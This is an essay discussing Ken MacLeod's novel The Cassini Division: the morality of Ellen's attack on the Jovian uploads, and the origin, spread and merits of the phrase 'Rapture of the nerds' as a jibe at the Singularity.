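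Even on these readings, the comets may also have killed Jovians who weren't hostile. The best defence of killing them all comes from Farrell's point about speed. One calendar week is about nineteen years to the fast folk. The Jovians who made the agreement could have been sincere and still have had no control over whoever was in charge when the ships arrived. If no Jovian can guarantee what the others, or its own successors, will do, humans can't make a lasting peace with any of them.

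That makes the whole planet dangerous without making everyone on it guilty. The Division also had at least one milder option earlier. Instead of just warning the colonists about the viruses, it could have forced their ships back at the wormhole. This would have been brutal to the traders, but far less so than destroying a civilisation.

According to a commenter on MacLeod's reply, Reid points out near the end of the novel that the Solar Union would have been better off letting the Jovians run rampant through the wormhole towards New Mars, and quips, "What are socialists for?" If he is right, the attack protected a colony of capitalists at the Union's expense. That counts in the Division's favour, because it makes the attack look less like selfishness and more like defence of others, though it doesn't reduce the number of innocent dead. The commenter argues that defending others is still consistent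 with the true knowledge, because your interests can include what happens to other people.

Ellen's original plan should be judged separately from her final decision. When she wanted to strike without warning, no human had spoken with the Jovians, and she believed they felt nothing. By the end she has evidence that some of them are hostile and that they are conscious, so both *p* and *F* have gone up. The final decision is defensible if the threat was immediate and nothing else could stop it. The original plan is not defensible, because later events can't justify a decision she made without knowing about them. Kara.Reviews, which finds Ellen "uncomfortably genocide-happy", has good reason to complain that the plot conveniently bails her out.

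The story is also a poor test of trust in general. Luke, another commenter on Shalizi's essay, objected that the fast folk were never particularly trustworthy. They were mass murderers who kept slaves, which would make even their descendants hard to trust. Luke would have opposed them "even if I were a Kantian", that is, a believer in the kind of binding morality that the true knowledge rejects.

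Sullivan likewise blames the danger on the Jovians' origins, arguing that they are selfish and aggressive because they come from people who were. He points to kinder fast minds elsewhere in MacLeod's fiction. The first ones in the Fall Revolution series were innocent, and humans wiped them out. He also reads the series as hinting that a friendly socialist fast mind created and ran the Solar Union. If so, Ellen has spent her life defending a society created by the kind of being she thinks nobody can trust.

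A commenter on Farrell's essay wondered whether, if Ellen's crew had made it home, the Union would have let her off because she was right, "albeit for philosophically dubious reasons". The commenter thought that if humans ever met another alien civilisation, nobody should let Ellen anywhere near first contact.

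## Did the novel give the world the phrase "Rapture of the nerds"?

"The Rapture of the nerds" is a mocking name for the Singularity, and people who credit anyone with it usually credit MacLeod. He probably didn't invent it, but *The Cassini Division* seems to have done a lot to spread it. The novel's wording is slightly different. SF Encyclopedia's entry on the Singularity gives it as "the Rapture for nerds" and attributes it to a character. In *Cory Doctorow and Charlie Stross* (2012), a discussion on the online forum the WELL, a reader named Jef Poskanzer remembered the character as Ellen, mocking the Outwarders. The line would fit her dream argument with the boy who wants to upload, though Poskanzer didn't mention a scene.

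### What the joke means

The Rapture is an event that many evangelical Christians, especially in the United States, expect near the end of the world. In the most popular version, Christ suddenly takes all true believers, both the living and the resurrected dead, up to heaven. Everyone else stays behind to face years of disaster.

The idea of the Rapture was widespread in American popular culture when the novel came out. Williams (1999) described bumper stickers warning that "in the event of the Rapture, this car will be driverless", and adventure novels for teenagers set in a mysteriously emptied America, in *On our way to the technorapture*. Williams also cited a 1980s poll in which 39% of Americans agreed with two television preachers that nuclear war was inevitable and that the Rapture would follow it. Roberts and Hogan recall that a tiny Christian press had a massive hit at the turn of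 the millennium with a series of novels about the end of the world.

So Ellen's joke needed no explaining. She is telling people like the boy in her dream, who pride themselves on being rational, that they have reinvented a belief they would laugh at if they heard it from a preacher.

### Who said it first?

MacLeod denies coining the phrase in an essay for the magazine Aeon. Charles Stross, a science fiction writer and a friend of his, backed him up in the WELL discussion, saying that MacLeod had got it from somewhere else, though Stross couldn't remember where. Four years earlier, in an article that Canavan (2008) quoted on a blog, Stross had referred to what MacLeod "dubbed" the rapture of the nerds. The two statements don't really conflict, since you can dub something with a name you heard from somebody else.

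No dated use of the exact phrase from before 1998 has been found, but the comparison with religion is older. In March 1995 the British newspaper The Observer ran a cover story, *The Tomorrow People* (McClellan, 1995), on the Extropians, a Californian movement of programmers, philosophy graduates and libertarians who hoped to upload themselves and live forever. McClellan found them charming, and the headline material called them a "boundlessly optimistic Californian cult". Their leader, Max More, had grown up in Bristol with older brothers whose fundamentalist Christianity left him in "bemused horror".

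The Extropians had the same argument among themselves. In December 1996, in a thread on their mailing list called "Singularity-worship", somebody wrote that there is no heaven and will be no Singularity, and that a good posthuman future would take hard work. Eliezer Yudkowsky (1996), in *Re: Singularity-worship*, objected to the suggestion that he was sitting idle, and pointed to his web page on how to enhance intelligence with existing technology.

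By June 1999, according to Williams, Extropians were jokingly calling the coming changes "the technorapture". The novel came out in the United States a month later, but the London edition had been out since the previous year. The Extropians may well have come up with their term independently. With so many people making nearly the same joke, MacLeod could easily have picked up his version in conversation or online and been the first to put it in a book. Pawel Frelik, a scholar of science fiction writing in the Los Angeles Review of Books in 2012, credits the novel with the first use, which could be true even though MacLeod didn't coin the phrase.

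### From "for nerds" to "of the nerds"

The earliest dated reuse is in Shalizi's review of 25 September 1999, which keeps MacLeod's wording in the title and again in the text, in brackets after the word "Singularity". Shalizi was already using the phrase as a nickname for the whole idea, not just as an insult to the Outwarders.

The wording had not changed in November 2005, when Damien Sullivan remarked on a science fiction newsgroup that people sometimes quoted MacLeod for the line. By 2007 it was changing. An article in The American Interest that year used "The Rapture for Nerds" as a subheading, but the paragraph below it gave "the rapture of the nerds" as MacLeod's own name for the Singularity in *The Cassini Division*. *The Progressive Apocalypse and Other Futurismic Delights* (Doctorow, July 2007) used "of the nerds" and left out the novel, saying only that MacLeod "calls the Singularity"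 by that name.

The science fiction writer Cory Doctorow had evidently been using the line for some time. Damien Broderick, who had written a book about the Singularity, complained in the comments that Doctorow was repeating MacLeod's "sarcastic jab" yet again, and said it had been amusing "the first couple of times".

Nobody seems to have explained why "for" became "of". The 1984 film comedy *Revenge of the Nerds* may have helped, since it makes the new version sound like a title. The change also shifts the meaning a little, because "the Rapture for nerds" sounds like a poor substitute for the real thing, while "the Rapture of the nerds" just says who gets taken.

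The more serious problem is that the phrase gets attributed to MacLeod himself instead of the character who says it. A participant in the WELL discussion quoted a New York Times article that presented it as MacLeod's own description of the Singularity. *the rapture of the nerds* (2009), a blog post from New Zealand, credited him with coining the tagline, probably to "lampoon" people's breathless enthusiasm for uploading. Outside his fiction, MacLeod is sceptical about machine minds, so the attribution isn't absurd. But in the novel the jibe comes from a woman who hates the Outwarders and believes, wrongly as it turns out, that uploads feel nothing, so quoting it as the author's verdict is misleading.

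Other writers soon used the phrase without crediting anyone. Stross did so on his blog in *The 21st century*, a list of questions and answers about the future. His answer on the Singularity begins "Forget it." A hostile blogger turned the phrase into a label for people, "singularitarian nerd-rapturists", in *james hughes flogs for robot cult* (2009).

Doctorow and Stross used the phrase as the title of their 2012 novel, *The Rapture of the Nerds*. In it, only about a billion people are left on Earth, and the rest have uploaded themselves into a cloud of computers built from dismantled planets. The hero, Huw Jones, is a Welsh potter who hates technology and whose parents have gone to the cloud. He goes to Libya for jury duty on new technology and catches a virus that makes him a mouthpiece for an alien ambassador. He ends up in the cloud, testifying before a galactic tribunal that is deciding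 whether to wipe out everyone who still has a body. Frelik found the book very funny but thought it had "little else to offer".

Despite the book's mocking title, Doctorow and Stross both had some sympathy for the idea of the Singularity. Doctorow described the book's attitude as "measured ambivalence" and said that parts of the Singularity story excited him as much as they did its promoters. Stross called himself "a skeptic, not a hater" and thought uploading to "AI heaven" would be "kind of cool".

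### Does the comparison prove anything?

The phrase implies an argument, roughly that the Singularity resembles the Rapture, the Rapture is a fantasy, and so the Singularity is probably a fantasy too.

There are real likenesses:

- **A chosen few.** Somebody goes and somebody stays behind. One commenter on Doctorow's essay expected the Singularity to produce haves and have-nots, as everything else in history has. Another promised to scoop up all the have-nots personally and find each of them a simulated life they would like. Doctorow saw a resemblance in how people qualify, too. In an article about the inventor Ray Kurzweil, which the Lifeboat Foundation hosts, he joked that if you are "pure and kosher" you will live to see your flesh slough away. Kurzweil had written a book on how to stay alive long enough for technology to make people immortal, so in this case clean living mostly meant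 looking after your health.
- **Sudden change.** Believers expect to vanish in an instant. In the most extreme version of the Singularity, intelligence explodes within hours and everybody uploads.
- **Escape from death.** Kurzweil hopes to get his dead father back. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he has kept 50 boxes of his father's letters, bills and other papers to feed into a computer. He expects an AI to send tiny robots to collect DNA from the grave, and others into his own brain to collect his memories of the man.

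The religion scholars Geraci and Robinson (2019) find further parallels in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*. They argue that the forecasts of Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec borrow their structure from Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. Both divide the world in two, into body and mind or hardware and software. In both, people feel trapped in a world that fails them, and a glorious new world replaces it, where they live on in better bodies or as uploads. Some Christians expect Christ to reign on Earth for a thousand years before God destroys it, and these forecasters similarly expect technology to create a paradise on Earth before machines displace biological life.

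The forecasters didn't necessarily get their ideas from the Bible. In *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-Millennial Imagination, 1626–2030*, Hughes describes the wish to transform human life as ancient and common to many cultures, with religion as its only outlet until the Enlightenment provided others. If he is right, the religious and technological hopes look alike because people have always wanted the same things, such as not dying. People also prayed for cures long before medicine could provide them, and this is no reason to distrust medicine.

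The comparison does make the believers' confidence weaker evidence for the Singularity. Someone who badly wants to live forever may predict the Singularity whether or not it is coming. If they would be just as confident either way, their confidence shouldn't change anyone's estimate of how likely it is. This removes a reason to believe the forecast without giving a reason to think it is false.

Wishful thinking should be easiest to see in the dates people predict. The New York Times article also quoted Kevin Kelly, an editor at Wired, who said that people who predict a utopia always predict it will arrive before they die. Kurzweil was born in 1948 and, according to The American Interest, expects the Singularity in about 2045, when he would be 97. He can expect to see it only if his advice on staying alive works. This is a good reason to distrust his date, but it has little bearing on whether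 the Singularity could happen.

A critic could instead argue from the track record. People have predicted the end of the world for two thousand years, and every predicted date that has passed was wrong. If the Singularity belongs with those predictions, it deserves a very low probability. But it could equally belong with predictions about technology, many of which came true. The nickname doesn't help us choose between the two groups, because that depends on how the forecasters reached their conclusion.

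Defenders of the Singularity say the likeness ends here. In *Will the "Geek Rapture" Nonsense Ever Stop?*, the blogger Singularity Utopia (2011) calls the Singularity the opposite of religion because it relies on human abilities, not supernatural powers. Broderick made a similar reply to Doctorow, saying that the Singularity is a metaphor from science, taken from the steep upward curve of an exponential graph, and that nobody expects Jesus to be there.

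This reply is partly fair. Anyone can check whether computers are improving, and Vinge gave a range of dates, ending in 2030, that can turn out wrong. But Broderick also suggested that some of the dead might come back if their heads had been frozen, and he admitted that everything beyond the graph is guesswork mixed with "desperate hope", so the comparison seems fair for that part.

Doctorow's argument is better than the nickname he borrowed. He wrote that people who think the world is getting worse expect it to end in an apocalypse, while people who believe in progress expect to run out of things to improve. He considers both illusions, because people fill the gaps in their picture of the future with the present. This is a good reason to distrust detailed descriptions of life after the Singularity, but it doesn't weaken Vinge's case much, because he also thought nobody could foresee what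 came afterwards.

How well the joke fits also depends on which Singularity it is about. Sullivan (2005), in *Which Singularity Don't You Want?*, sorted the meanings of the word from the most extreme to the most sensible. The most extreme is what he called the "Technorapture", in which everybody uploads within hours and perhaps leaves the physical universe. More modest versions involve copies, backups and very long lives, or intelligence that keeps improving itself. The most modest holds only that brains are machines that people will learn to understand and improve. The nickname suits the Technorapture well, but it is a weak objection to the most modest version, which bears little resemblance to a religious rapture.

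### The nerds were right

Sullivan also pointed out that the nerds were "*right*", which people who quote the line tend to forget. Uploading works in the novel as the Outwarders hoped, and the uploads have experiences. Peter Tillman, another member of the newsgroup, replied that the uploads were conscious and lively until Ellen zapped them.

Tillman also asked how likely posthumans hostile to humanity would be to leave themselves open to such a crude attack. Sullivan agreed that it wasn't very likely, but thought the Jovians might have been short of materials after their ancestors' collapse.

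Tillman's retort points to a difference between the Outwarders and believers in the Rapture that the joke hides. Believers who go up in the Rapture are safe for good because God is looking after them. The Outwarders succeeded in uploading themselves, but they still depended on hardware in the solar system, which their enemies could hit with comets. Their own minds had failed them long before that. A plot in which uploading works but doesn't bring salvation is a more interesting criticism of the Outwarders than Ellen's joke, and it doesn't require anyone to deny that uploading is possible.

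### The word "nerds"

The phrase is also a social insult. In his message of October 2000, Robin Hanson took the novel as an attack on people like himself, though he didn't use the phrase. In 1995 McClellan had picked him out as the chief thinker in the Extropians' magazine.

Hanson reads MacLeod as accusing technologists of selfishness. In his reading, the settlers who side with Earth are "beautiful people" who have plenty of sex, while the Outwarders are nerds out for their own glory. The technology works as promised, but selfishness ruins the people who have it. First they get lost in virtual reality, and whenever they are powerful they grab so much that everybody else unites to kill them. Hanson compares this portrayal to the Ferengi, the greedy traders in Star Trek, who are useful to have around but can't be trusted with power.

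He agreed that people on the mailing list struck outsiders, on average, as more selfish and less sophisticated, and that ordinary people deeply fear giving such people power. But he argued that their values would hardly matter, because small groups with special technology have almost never steered history. In his view, large social forces cause most change, and coalitions of many kinds of people control any organisation big enough to dominate others. He called the idea of a few nerds taking over the world from an obscure lab "just fantasy". He thought they could at most make people pay attention to what was coming.

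This was certainly true of the Extropians at the time. McClellan counted about 360 paid-up members and another 500 people following the mailing list, and More admitted that their institute was barely getting by. Hanson's reply is weaker as a general answer, because it works only if the change is gradual. He was arguing from the past, and a sudden Singularity would be unlike the past. If the first group to create greater-than-human minds pulled far ahead within days, no coalition would have time to form around it, and that group's values would matter enormously.

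It also doesn't refute the moral charge, since people can be selfish without being powerful. But if Hanson is right about how change happens, uploading would spread through society as other technologies have, and most people who uploaded wouldn't be nerds.
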